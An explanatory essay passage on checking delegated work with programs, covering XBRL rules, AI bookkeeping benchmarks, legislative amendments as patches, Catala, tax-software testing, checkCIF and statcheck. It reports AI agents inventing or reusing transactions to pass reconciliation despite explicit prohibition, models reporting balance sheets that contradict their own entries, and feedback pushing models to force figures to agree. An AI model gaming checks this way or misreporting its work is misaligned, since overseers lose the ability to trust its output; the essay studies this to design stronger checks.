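| Tags for basic and diluted earnings per share | 3,257 |
| Presentation of the cash flow statement | 2,542 |
| Relationships between neighbouring items | 2,213 |
| Tags for the transition to a new accounting standard | 1,295 |
| Sums in the main financial statements | 1,276 |

These five rules produced just over 35% of all the errors, and the rule for sums produced only about 4%. Most of the errors in the table concern how companies labelled or arranged their figures. The counts don't give an error rate, because the committee had not yet counted the filings that passed each rule.

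The rules seem to help. Errors fell each year for the rules the SEC had adopted, and foreign companies, whose accounting standards the SEC's rules don't cover, had a higher error rate. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025) adds that one service provider was responsible for most of the cash flow errors. An AI agent that many companies use could repeat a mistake in the same way.

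A good rule also takes time to test. At the 2025 meeting, Campbell Pryde, who attended for the committee, recommended issuing each rule a year before the SEC adopts it. Testing during that year may turn up unusual filings that the rule wrongly flags. By October 2026, the committee had approved 202 automated checks.

One of those checks looks for errors of scale, such as when a company enters a whole statement in thousands although the figures are in millions. Every amount is then wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the totals still add up. To detect the error, a program needs a figure from elsewhere, such as last year's statement.

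Language models have been a poor substitute for these programs. *FinAuditing* (Thrift, 2026) describes a benchmark based on 218 real XBRL filings in which models scored under 14% on auditing tasks. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary program can already add up the figures reliably.

### Agents that keep books for months

Most of these tests cover a single set of accounts. In 2025 the company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested how well agents do when each month's work builds on the last. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the models had to close the books (complete each month's records and confirm that the balances are right) for a real business, using a year of its finances.

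A Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, includes passages from Penrose's report and answers from the team. The agents received the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions. They began each month in a new session, with tools for querying the records and running Python. Before starting the next month, they had to reconcile the ledger's balances with those on outside statements.

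Claude and Grok 4 performed about as well as certified accountants for the first few months, then got worse but still passed the reconciliation checks. According to Penrose's report, agents could pass by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One agent, struggling with plus and minus signs, decided to "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference", although the instructions explicitly prohibited this. A team member wrote that the prohibition made the practice less common at first, but that the models eventually ignored it.

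Errors also carried over into later months, because one month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. In one case, an account's opening balance for the month differed from its bank statement by more than $100,000. The agents could see such differences but often couldn't trace them, so they did nothing or made only a first attempt at the month's work.

Claude also actually made the kind of mistake described in the train fare example. It recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, but the company counts hosting as a direct cost of what it sells. Total spending was unaffected. One reader objected that an outside accountant couldn't be expected to know how the company treats hosting, but the team replied that earlier entries showed this. A program could flag any supplier whose category differs from previous months. This would work for a monthly hosting bill but not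 for train fares, since each journey may have a different purpose.

These results call for some caution because Penrose has a commercial interest in AI accounting, tested the models on one company, and charted only the best of three runs for each model. The models are also well over a year old.

Later studies don't repeat the test. Benchek and colleagues, who work for the companies Mercor and Ramp, gave nine models 160 separate month-end tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. This second figure matters more to someone who won't check the work. The researchers had selected tasks that earlier models did poorly on, so scores on ordinary bookkeeping would probably be higher.

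Of 74 classified failures by the three best models, none involved a problem with using tools, and most were errors of reasoning. For example, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. It had mistaken a program director's report for the donor's written permission, an error that adding up the accounts wouldn't expose.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) follows agents from month to month in a simulated company. But the agent's main goal is to keep the company from running out of cash, and each month it can raise funds, close the books or do neither. The simulation therefore tests whether an agent chooses to do the bookkeeping more than whether its books are right, so we don't know whether the newest agents would still go wrong over a year of real accounts.

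### Balancing figures and outside records

A plug is an accounting entry that exists only to make the numbers agree. Suppose an agent has lost the pizza entry, so the ledger shows closing cash of 820 but the recorded balance is 700. The agent can add an entry called "Sundries" that moves 120 out of Cash and into Office. Both sides are then equal, and closing cash is 700 again. An entry of the right size can close any gap between two totals.

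An agent can therefore satisfy any invariant that depends only on the file, because it can edit both sides of the equation. An invariant that checks the file against an outside record is harder to satisfy falsely, but Penrose's test shows that an outside total isn't enough. The agents couldn't change the bank's balance, so they changed the ledger until it matched.

A stronger check matches each cash entry to a separate line on the bank statement by date, amount and payee. This catches invented payments, which match no line, and old transactions that the agent reuses to fill a gap, because their lines are already matched to the original entries. An entry labelled "Sundries" might match on date and amount but fail on payee because the bank statement names a pizzeria.

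The books and the bank statement will sometimes differ for legitimate reasons, such as a payment the bank hasn't processed yet. AccountingBench allowed small differences for these cases. Requiring the agent to list each pending payment would be safer, because each one can then be checked against next month's statement.

Entries that involve no cash need to be checked against something other than bank records. At the Indian company Satyam, staff recorded about 100 fictitious sales invoices a month from 2003 to 2008, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Each invoice was recorded as both revenue and money owed by a customer, so the two sides of the entry were equal, and no payment was due to appear at the bank yet. Auditors can discover fictitious invoices by phoning the customers, according to another article in the journal.

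An outside record is only useful if the agent can't alter it. The treasurer should download the bank statement personally or have a separate program do it, because an agent that saves the statement to its own folder could change it there. An agent with permission to make payments can also create real bank transactions that match its entries.

Giving an agent feedback from an internal check can make it less likely to report a problem. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had models turn invoices, contracts and bank statements into ledger entries and a balance sheet. A program then added up each model's entries and listed where the result differed from its balance sheet, and the model could revise its work once. For three models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

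In 23 other cases, the researchers had planted a contradiction in the documents, such as an invoice with the wrong total. The right answer was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified about 12 fewer of these cases after feedback, a drop of 52 percentage points. The other two models dropped by 13 and 17 points, or only about three and four cases. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed models towards making the numbers agree when they should have questioned the documents.

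### A lens from ledger to statement

A financial statement is a view of the ledger, and its *get* is simple. For each category *c*,

*get*(*s*)(*c*) = the sum of all amounts in ledger *s* with category *c*

The treasurer's statement shows grants of 1,000, spending of 300 and a surplus of 700.

A program should calculate these figures even if an agent wrote the entries, because some models report balance sheets that don't match their own entries. Tumpati and colleagues compared the two. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the model reported the correct one in only 6.7%. GPT-5 scored about 46% on both measures.

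*Put* is the difficult part. Suppose someone changes total spending on the statement from 300 to 310, and the surplus to 690. The ledger has four payments, and there are 286 ways to increase them by a total of ten dollars, in whole dollars, without lowering any, so *put* needs a rule for choosing one.

| Rule | New ledger |
|---|---|
| Raise every payment in proportion | Paper 41.33, train fare 62, pizza 124, server 82.67 |
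| Raise the largest payment | Pizza 130, the rest unchanged |
| Add a balancing entry | "Adjustment" 10, the rest unchanged |

Each ledger gives total spending of 310, so all three rules satisfy PutGet. All three also leave the ledger alone if the total hasn't changed, so they satisfy GetPut. The third rule writes a plug, which the lens laws allow.

For a budget, the treasurer might want the first rule, because the amounts are plans and the group can decide to spread an increase evenly. But the ledger records payments that have already happened. The bank paid out 300, so all 286 allocations and the balancing entry are false. If spending really was 310, a payment is missing or an amount is wrong, and someone has to find the error.

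*Put* should therefore reject a changed total and accept only changes to individual entries. The program can then recalculate the statement. If the ledger and an outside record still differ by 10, the statement should show an unexplained difference of 10 until someone finds the cause.

A reviewer should see the entries behind each changed total. If an agent has moved the train fare, the two statements show the same spending and the same surplus, so a reviewer who looks only at those will miss it. A more useful report would look like this:

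| Category | Before | After | Entry responsible | Bank payment | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 60 | 0 | Train fare, moved to Events | 60, matched | None |
| Events | 120 | 180 | Train fare, moved from Travel | 60, matched | None |

The report should name and link to the supporting document, because agents often cite the wrong one. In one part of the FinBalance experiment, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Telling the model to be more careful about citations lowered this by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4.

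The train fare has no receipt to link to, so the treasurer would have to ask whoever made the journey.

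## Contracts, statutes and tax rules

A treasurer can check a ledger against a bank statement, but no outside record shows what a contract or statute ought to say. A program can check some layers of the text more fully than others.

| Layer | What it contains | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Numbering, cross-references and defined terms | Whether every section that the text refers to exists, and whether each defined term has exactly one definition |
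| Change history | The original text and its amendments, in order | Whether applying the amendments to the original gives the current wording |
| Meaning | Who has to do what, and when | Whether a calculation behaves as it should, once someone has written it as code |

A lease can have perfect numbering and the wrong rent, so a pass in one layer says little about the others.

### Amendments as patches

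In an ordinary Word file, "section 4(2)" may be only typed text. Legislative XML labels each section, subsection and reference, so a program can follow a reference to its target. A widely used version is Akoma Ntoso, which became an international standard with OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0. Part 1* (2018). UNSCEB-HLCM's *AKN4UN Management of Modifications*, a guide for United Nations bodies, explains how to record changes in this format. Tags in the amended document mark insertions and deletions, and separate metadata describes the modifications and when provisions are in force.

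COHUBICOL's *Akoma Ntoso* quotes the standard's principle of keeping the legislator's words separate from anything added by whoever marks up the text. An agent that adds markup should therefore leave the official text unchanged. To check this, a program can remove the markup and test whether the remaining text matches the official text exactly.

Programmers call a recorded change to a text a patch, and an amendment works the same way. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the original statute and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are its amendments in order, the current wording is

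*s*<sub>*n*</sub> = *p*<sub>*n*</sub>(…*p*<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>))…)

The order of amendments matters. If one replaces "30 days" with "45 days" and the next replaces "45 days" with "60 days", applying the second one first fails because the original contains no "45 days" to replace.

Lawyers call the up-to-date text the consolidated version. In France, this version has no legal value, and only the original and the ordered amendments are authentic (Silber, 2023, *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*). The consolidated version is therefore calculated from them, much like closing cash in the ledger, and a program that has the authentic texts can recalculate it to check an agent's work.

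### From 30 days to 45

Suppose section 4(2) of an invented statute reads "The registrar may extend the deadline in section 3 by 30 days." An amendment replaces "30 days" with "45 days". A program can run four checks:

1. "30 days" appears exactly once in the old section 4(2), so the instruction is unambiguous.
2. Reversing the change restores the old statute, character for character.
3. Nothing outside section 4(2) has changed.
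4. Every cross-reference, including the one to section 3, still leads to a provision that exists.

The patch has to record where the change was made. If section 4(2) also gave applicants 45 days to appeal, a reversal that replaced every "45 days" would shorten that deadline as well.

If an agent rewrites the whole subsection as "The registrar shall extend the deadline in section 3 by 45 days," the registrar can no longer refuse an extension, but all four checks pass. The old text contained "30 days" once, putting the old subsection back restores the statute, the other sections are unchanged, and section 3 still exists.

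A narrower permitted region would expose the error. The amendment specifies the exact words to replace, so a program can make the same edit and compare its result with the agent's.

### How the US House runs amendments

Since 1929, committees of the US House of Representatives have had to show how each bill they approve would change existing law. For large bills, applying thousands of amendments could take weeks. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes a system that automates much of this work. It translates each amendment into commands, finds the cited law in a database and runs the commands on it. For the invented statute, the main commands would be `strike search("30 days"); insert "45 days";`. If the phrase occurs more than once and the bill doesn't say to replace it "each place it appears", the system gives a warning or an error.

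This works partly because drafters use such a small vocabulary. In 284,094 amending phrases from 2005 to 2018, 130 words were enough to cover 97.3%. On bills from the 117th Congress (2021–2022), the results were:

| Outcome | Share of 194,151 amendments |
|---|---|
| Translated into commands | 94.5% |
| Cited law not found | 12.35% |
| Law found, but the change failed | 11.28% |
| Completed | 69.15% |

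Laws were missing mostly because the database was incomplete. A change could also fail because of bad data, but the cause was often a drafting error, such as a typo or a conflict with another amendment. These failures are useful because the drafter can correct the bill. However, the 69.15% is a completion rate, and the evaluation didn't compare the resulting texts with versions prepared by lawyers.

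The system inserts only words the drafter wrote, so it is very unlikely to turn "may" into "shall" by itself. For delegated work, an agent could propose the commands and a program could run them, as in PatchWrite.

The Clerk of the House (2025) reported that 432 House staff had access to the advanced edition of the software. People still prepare the official US Code because that work requires editorial judgment.

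In France, the 2024 finance bill made 484 changes to the tax code. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard, 2025) describes an automated method that takes a few hours and succeeded more than 63% of the time on a difficult bill. That rate is far too low for someone to use the result without reading it. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany also lacks prompt and reliable consolidated statutes, and presents a test of language models built from 908 pairs of amendments and laws.

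### Catala and the French benefit rules

To check what a rule means, someone first has to write it in a form a computer can run. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) worked with lawyers to design a programming language for this, which they describe in *Catala*. They intend it for taxes, benefits, pensions and other parts of the law that amount to calculations.

Statutes are awkward to program because they tend to give the general rule first and the exceptions later. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a home. One paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000. Later ones raise the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples and for some recently widowed people. Programmers normally test for special cases first, which makes it harder for a lawyer to match the code to the statute. In Catala, each piece of code sits beside the paragraph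 it implements, and the programmer marks it as a general rule or an exception. When the program runs:

- If no exception applies, it uses the general rule.
- If one exception applies, it uses that instead.
- If two conflicting exceptions apply and nothing ranks them, it reports an error.

A single person who makes a profit of $300,000 therefore pays tax on $50,000 of it, and a qualifying couple pays nothing.

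Merigoux and colleagues also programmed the French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code. Their results matched the official online simulator in every case they could compare. They then read the code of OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator, and found a missing exception. The income cap doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied it. The careful reading that the translation required exposed this error, which the test cases had not revealed. OpenFisca's developers corrected it.

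A larger Catala program covers French housing benefits. Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, describes it as a replication of CRISTAL, the system the benefits agency uses. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that looks for households covered by no rule or by conflicting rules. The tool generated 186,390 tests for the 19,655-line program in under seven hours of computing time.

*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that the French tax authority's program relies on M, a language from 1990 that outsiders had to reverse engineer. Researchers gave M an exact definition and wrote a modern compiler for it, which they are using to find errors and hope eventually to use for proofs.

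Readable code doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students a Catala version of part of section 121 in which they had reversed a comparison, writing "at least" where the law required "at most". After a short introduction, seven students said they could certify the code, but only two of those seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging because the students were French, had never programmed, and were reading American law, but it is a warning for anyone relying on a lawyer's approval.

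### Testing tax software without the right answers

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, tested tax software without needing correct returns to check it against. They used metamorphic relations, comparing imaginary taxpayers who differ in only one or two respects. For example, a blind taxpayer should never do worse than a sighted one who is otherwise identical.

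With help from legal and tax experts, the researchers wrote 16 relations for OpenTaxSolver, a free program, and tested each one for 15 minutes on randomly generated taxpayers. They found no failures in the 2018 and 2019 versions, but seven relations failed in the 2020 version and six in the 2021 version. The table shows four of the 2020 failures, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Relation | Failed tests |
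|---|---|
| Couples with incomes over $56,844 gain nothing by claiming the earned income credit | 18,258 of 18,258 |
| Married people who file separately gain nothing by claiming it | 16,381 of 19,936 |
| Couples with incomes of $180,000 or more gain nothing by claiming the education credit | 18,166 of 18,193 |
| An eligible couple who claim a larger education credit don't do worse | 33 of 18,096 |

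In the first three rows, the program accepted claims without properly checking whether the taxpayer was eligible. The researchers attribute the fourth to rounding when the refund is close to zero. These mistakes can be expensive, because US tax courts don't accept misuse of tax software as a defence against penalties.

The relation for people filing separately passed again in 2021, although nobody had fixed the program. The law had changed to let these people claim the credit, so a pass didn't show that the program was checking eligibility.

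### A tax that jumps at 10,000

Suppose the tax is 10% on income up to 10,000 and 20% on anything above that. A faulty program charges 20% on the whole income of anyone who earns more than 10,000. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models can make this kind of mistake when asked to write tax software.

Both programs charge 1,000 on an income of 10,000. On 10,001, the correct tax is 1,000.20 and the faulty program charges 2,000.20. A relation that requires tax never to fall as income rises would miss the fault, since the tax does rise. A better relation is that one more unit of income adds at most one unit of tax:

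*T*(*x* + 1) − *T*(*x*) ≤ 1

This exposes the fault, but only if the tester tries an income of 10,000. With 300 random whole-number incomes up to 100,000, the chance of that is about 0.3%. The tester should therefore try the incomes on either side of each threshold. Alternatively, because the highest rate is 20%, a stricter relation can compare any two incomes *x* < *y*:

*T*(*y*) − *T*(*x*) ≤ 0.2(*y* − *x*)

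| Change in income | Correct rise in tax | Faulty rise | At most 1 per extra unit? | At most 0.20 per extra unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 10,001 | 0.20 | 1,000.20 | Fails | Fails |
| 10,000 to 12,000 | 400 | 1,400 | Passes | Fails |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | Passes | Fails |

When the threshold lies between the two incomes, the faulty program's tax rises by 0.2*y* − 0.1*x*. That exceeds the limit by 0.1*x*, so the stricter relation catches the fault for any positive *x*.

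Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues also test rates of change, but one of their tests would miss this fault. It measures the average rate from a starting income up to the threshold, then from the same starting income to a point above the threshold, and requires the second rate to be higher. With incomes of 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000, the correct program gives 10% and 15% and the faulty one gives 10% and 40%, so both pass. The test does catch a program that charges everyone the same flat rate, but it needs an upper limit on the second rate to catch this fault.

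Sometimes the law itself contains a jump. The US child tax credit shrinks by $50 for every $1,000, or part of $1,000, by which a married couple's income exceeds $400,000. If their income rises from $400,000 to $400,001, they lose $50 of the credit. A correct program would therefore fail a test requiring that one extra dollar of income add at most a dollar of tax. The tester has to list such jumps as exceptions, with the amounts from the statute, because otherwise an agent might break a correct program to make the test pass.

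### Having models translate the law

Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions to program about 15% of section 121. Language models could save time, but the code they write can parse or compile and still get the law wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's translations of French tax law were valid Catala. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn 13 US states' data-breach laws into Python that keeps their hierarchy and cross-references, and nearly all of it compiled.

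In October, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026, *Law And Order*) had models translate 26 US tax forms into Lean, a language for programs and proofs, with a separate function for each calculated cell. They ran the code on sample returns and had the model rewrite any function whose cell was wrong. They then tested the finished programs on returns that accountants had written and the models had not seen. The table gives the share of those returns with every cell right.

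| Model | Answers directly, with web search | Writes a program in one pass | Revises it using test results | Repairs it cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

This is strong evidence for having a model write and test a program instead of filling in the return itself. The evidence for cell-by-cell repair is weaker, because it helped GPT-5.5 greatly but both Claude models did better with ordinary revision. The test set contains 51 returns, but the program scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 returns, and the direct-answer scores would fit 50. The two methods may therefore not have been scored on exactly the same returns.

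The sample returns for the repairs came from OpenTaxSolver, whose earlier versions had missed eligibility conditions. The accountants' returns reduce the risk that models copied OpenTaxSolver's errors, but only for the situations those returns cover. The researchers didn't use Lean to prove that the code matches the tax rules for every taxpayer.

### From statute to logic and back

With most statutes there are no worked returns to test against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used a round trip instead:

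1. A model translates a rule from English into a logical formula.
2. In a new session, it translates the formula back into English.
3. In a third session, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If none exists, they are equivalent.

Comparing formulas avoids having to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. When the formulas differed, a model identified the step that had probably gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. The researchers tried this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules.

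| Rules | Translating model | Formulas agreed at first | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 attributed nearly every failure to the first translation, so it helped to have Claude find the faulty step instead. Exceptions, nested conditions and limits that depend on another quantity caused many of the remaining failures.

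Agreement is only moderate evidence that a translation is right. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the solver's check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law. But 8 of the 11 that had failed were faithful too, so most of those failures were false alarms. The other three had only minor errors.

Repairing formulas until they agree might also make them agree without making them accurate. In a separate check, the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. It flagged 15.1% of the passing rules as unrelated or contradictory, both before any repair and after each model had repaired its own work. By this rough measure, repair didn't make a pass less trustworthy. But neither this check nor the solver's is conclusive, and the solver can't detect a condition that the first and third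 translations both omit.

A similar method might help check the contract whose payment clause an agent has put into plain language. A model could translate the old and new clauses into logic in separate sessions, and a solver could compare them. If the agent had changed "thirty days" to "sixty days", the solver could return a payment on day 45 as a counterexample, since it would be late under the old clause and on time under the new one. Amrollahi and colleagues didn't test this, and they caution that their method treats each rule in isolation, while real provisions often depend on definitions elsewhere.

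Contracts also give models more opportunities to guess. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five models on questions about real contracts. The models were more accurate when they reasoned in a formal language, but they added assumptions that weren't in the contracts and sometimes gave plausible answers without running the solver.

### Vague on purpose

Many lawyers would object that this approach treats vagueness as a defect. The parties to a contract may choose "reasonable notice" because they can't foresee every situation, or because they couldn't agree on a number. A program that replaces that phrase with "14 days" changes the deal. Similarly, "may" in section 4(2) gives the registrar a choice, and no formula should determine how the registrar uses it.

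One reply is to check only the parts of a text that contain calculations or references. Merigoux and colleagues do this by limiting Catala to rules that leave little room for judgment. A program can also leave the judgment to a person. For example, a person can enter whether the notice was reasonable, and the program can then calculate the penalty. A comparison with the old contract can confirm that the words "reasonable notice" are still there.

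This is a good answer for tax forms and cross-references, but it leaves much of an ordinary contract unchecked. The boundary is also less clear than it sounds, because even calculations require interpretation. Catala counts durations in days, so the programmer has to decide what "two years" means. The period from 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2025 is 731 days rather than 730 because it includes a leap day, and someone could lose an exemption over the difference. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes researchers who rebuilt the benefit calculation and interviewed the officials who write the housing rules. They identified three types of small, unnoticed programming choices.

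An agent that turns section 4(2) into code has to decide whether the 45 days include weekends. It should ask the person who delegated the work, because a test based on the agent's own reading would pass either way.

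## Scientific data files and papers

Crystallographers built automated checks into publishing in the 1990s. Researchers who report a new crystal structure normally submit a data file in a standard format, the Crystallographic Information File (CIF), along with a report on that file from the program checkCIF. The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), which publishes several of the field's journals, runs the program.

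To determine a crystal's structure, a crystallographer directs X-rays at it and measures the intensity of thousands of reflections, the beams the crystal scatters in particular directions. Software then adjusts a model of the atoms until its predicted intensities match the measured ones as closely as possible. According to *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts* (Clegg, 2021), there are usually at least six to eight measurements for every number in the model, and sometimes 20 or more. Double-entry bookkeeping, by comparison, records each amount only twice.

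### What checkCIF tests

The first version of checkCIF checked mainly for missing entries and implausible values. *checkCIF validation ALERTS* (Spek, 2020) describes the current version, which adds about 500 tests from Spek's program PLATON. The tests have three bases.

| Basis | Examples |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The chemical formula matches the list of atoms. The reported fit between model and measurements matches a fresh calculation from the deposited data |
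| Physics and chemistry | Atoms in neighbouring molecules aren't too close together. The crystal has no symmetry that the authors missed |
| Form | No required entry is missing. Superscript marks come in pairs |

One of the physical tests, the Hirshfeld rigid-bond test, relies on the fact that two bonded atoms vibrate by about the same amount along their bond. X-rays scatter off electrons, so if the authors have named the wrong element, the model has too many or too few electrons at that position. The software compensates mainly by making the atom appear to vibrate more or less than it really does. The atom's vibration along the bond then no longer matches its neighbour's, and the program issues an alert.

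Alerts range from A, the most serious, to C, and a fourth level, G, is mostly for information. The level doesn't always reflect the physics. For example, IUCr's *author checklist* warns that a paper with more than five authors will get an A alert, which the authors answer by stating each person's role.

A submission can't proceed if its file has an A alert with no written response. The sample response in IUCr's *data requirements for structures* concerns a molecular weight that doesn't match the atoms because the authors counted some solvent in the formula but left it out of the model, which is a legitimate reason that a program couldn't have known. An editor then decides whether to reject the paper, ask for corrections or leave the matter to the referees. An agent preparing the file could get past the first stage with any plausible response, so the check still depends on someone reading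 the response.

Spek stresses that checkCIF does not settle whether to publish. Still, *Structure validation in chemical crystallography* reports that automated validation had essentially eliminated some long-standing errors, such as missed symmetry, from several IUCr journals, but not yet from many others. A clean report can also make people careless. IUCr's *Validating a small-unit-cell structure* lists "Blind reliance on checkCIF" among the reasons that avoidable mistakes still reach print.

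### Seventy fabricated structures

An editorial by Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2010) announced that at least 70 structures in one IUCr journal, published mainly in 2007, were fakes. The forgers had taken genuine measurements of a known compound, replaced one or more atoms in the model, and reported the result as a new compound. They produced 18 structures from a single set of measurements.

Replacing copper with zinc can work because copper has 29 electrons and zinc has 30, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. The fit was usually worse than for the real compound, but not by enough to cause concern. The forgers also deleted some reflections and changed the dimensions of the unit cell, the crystal's repeating block, by less than 4%, which made the reuse harder to notice.

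Spek discovered the fraud while testing the journal's checking programs on old files. Some structures had unexplained rigid-bond alerts and odd distances between the metal and its neighbours. In a single file, these look like poor work, and editors who had rejected similar submissions had taken them for incompetence or honest mistakes. The decisive evidence came from a program that compared the measurements in two files at a time and found identical data for supposedly different compounds.

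A better test of each file might have raised suspicion earlier, but its results would have been much easier to explain away than identical measurements for two compounds. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations* describes a method that uses quantum mechanics to calculate where the atoms should settle. For 20 of the fake organic structures, the atoms moved by around half an angstrom, about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The paper concludes that the published structures were clearly wrong, but concedes that their authors could have blamed misplaced hydrogen atoms.

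The journal announced more retractions in 2011 and 2012. The investigators could compare measurements only because authors had deposited them. Spek (2026) notes in *On the SHELX, PLATON and IUCr/checkCIF crystal structure validation platform* that IUCr's journals and other major journals now require such deposits.

A larger case began in 2022, when a preprint linked about 800 papers to a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of made-up or poor-quality articles. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which runs the main database of small-molecule structures, found 992 structures connected with these papers. By December 2025, it had retracted 686 of them and found no current concerns with 39, which left 267 unresolved (CCDC, 2025).

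Comparing measurements helped less this time. CCDC's *November 2023 Update on Our Ongoing Investigations* (2023) reports 36 entries whose reflection data were almost identical to those of another entry with a different formula, and adds that structures without deposited reflection data were especially hard to assess. The comparison also can't detect data invented from scratch. In Singh Chawla (2023), *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures*, the chemist François-Xavier Coudert says a carefully designed, physically realistic fake could probably escape detection, though it would not be easy to make.

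One of checkCIF's newer alerts flags data that fit the model too well. The standard model treats atoms as spheres, but real molecules have extra electrons in the bonds between atoms. Good measurements therefore leave a little unexplained electron density on the bonds, which is absent if someone calculated the data from the model.

### Recomputing statistics with statcheck and GRIM

Papers in psychology usually come with much less data, but their statistics often contain some redundancy. A typical result has a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, how many values could vary independently) and a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The program statcheck finds such results in the text and recomputes the *p*-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, which determine it.

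For a chi-squared test with two degrees of freedom, the calculation is short:

*p* = *e*<sup>−*x*/2</sup>

If the statistic *x* is 5.00, *p* is *e*<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about .08. A paper that reports .09 has an inconsistency, and one that reports .03 has a gross inconsistency, because the error makes a nonsignificant result look significant at the usual threshold of .05.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on over 250,000 *p*-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with significance tests had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. The rates per result were 9.7% and 1.4%, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as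 significant, perhaps because researchers check disappointing results more carefully.

Rates of reporting errors vary between samples. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found errors in 63.0% of articles and gross errors in 20.5%. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found inconsistencies in 38.7% of 173 articles. It excluded one article in which all 15 chi-squared tests had failed. One of these tests had a statistic of 9.8, 120 degrees of freedom and a reported *p* of .002, but statcheck calculated a *p* of 1. A statistic of 9.8 gives .002 with one degree of freedom, so the authors may have printed the number of participants where the degrees of freedom should be. Statcheck can show that the three numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

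*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) recommends against using statcheck at all. It argues that the program skips a result for almost any departure from the expected style, and that the output doesn't list the skipped results. In the philosophy study, statcheck couldn't read any results in 46 of 220 papers.

The critique also warns about one-tailed tests, which halve the *p*-value and which researchers may use if they predicted the direction of an effect. A *z* statistic of 1.80 gives a *p*-value of .036 with one tail and .072 with two, so a program that assumes two tails would report a gross error where there is none. It is hard to tell from the text which test the researchers used.

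However, the critique also cites a 2023 comparison of journals by Nuijten and Wicherts, which found evidence that reporting errors fell at journals that had added statcheck to peer review. Those journals may have differed in other ways, but statcheck can still help authors correct the results it does check, even though it skips many others.

Both objections matter less when an agent is revising an existing paper. A program can run statcheck on the old and new versions and report only the differences. Statcheck would flag a correct one-tailed test in both versions, so the program would not report it. If statcheck finds 40 results in the old version and 37 in the new one, the agent has deleted three or changed their format.

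Nick Brown and James Heathers devised an even simpler test, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), for averages of whole numbers. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 = 69.4. The nearest whole totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible.

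But the mistake could be in the number of people. If one person skipped the question, the mean of 3.47 could come from 19 answers adding up to 66. GRIM also gets weaker as samples grow. With 20 answers, only a fifth of all two-decimal means are possible, so the test would detect most random typing errors. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect any.

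### One molecule, many notations

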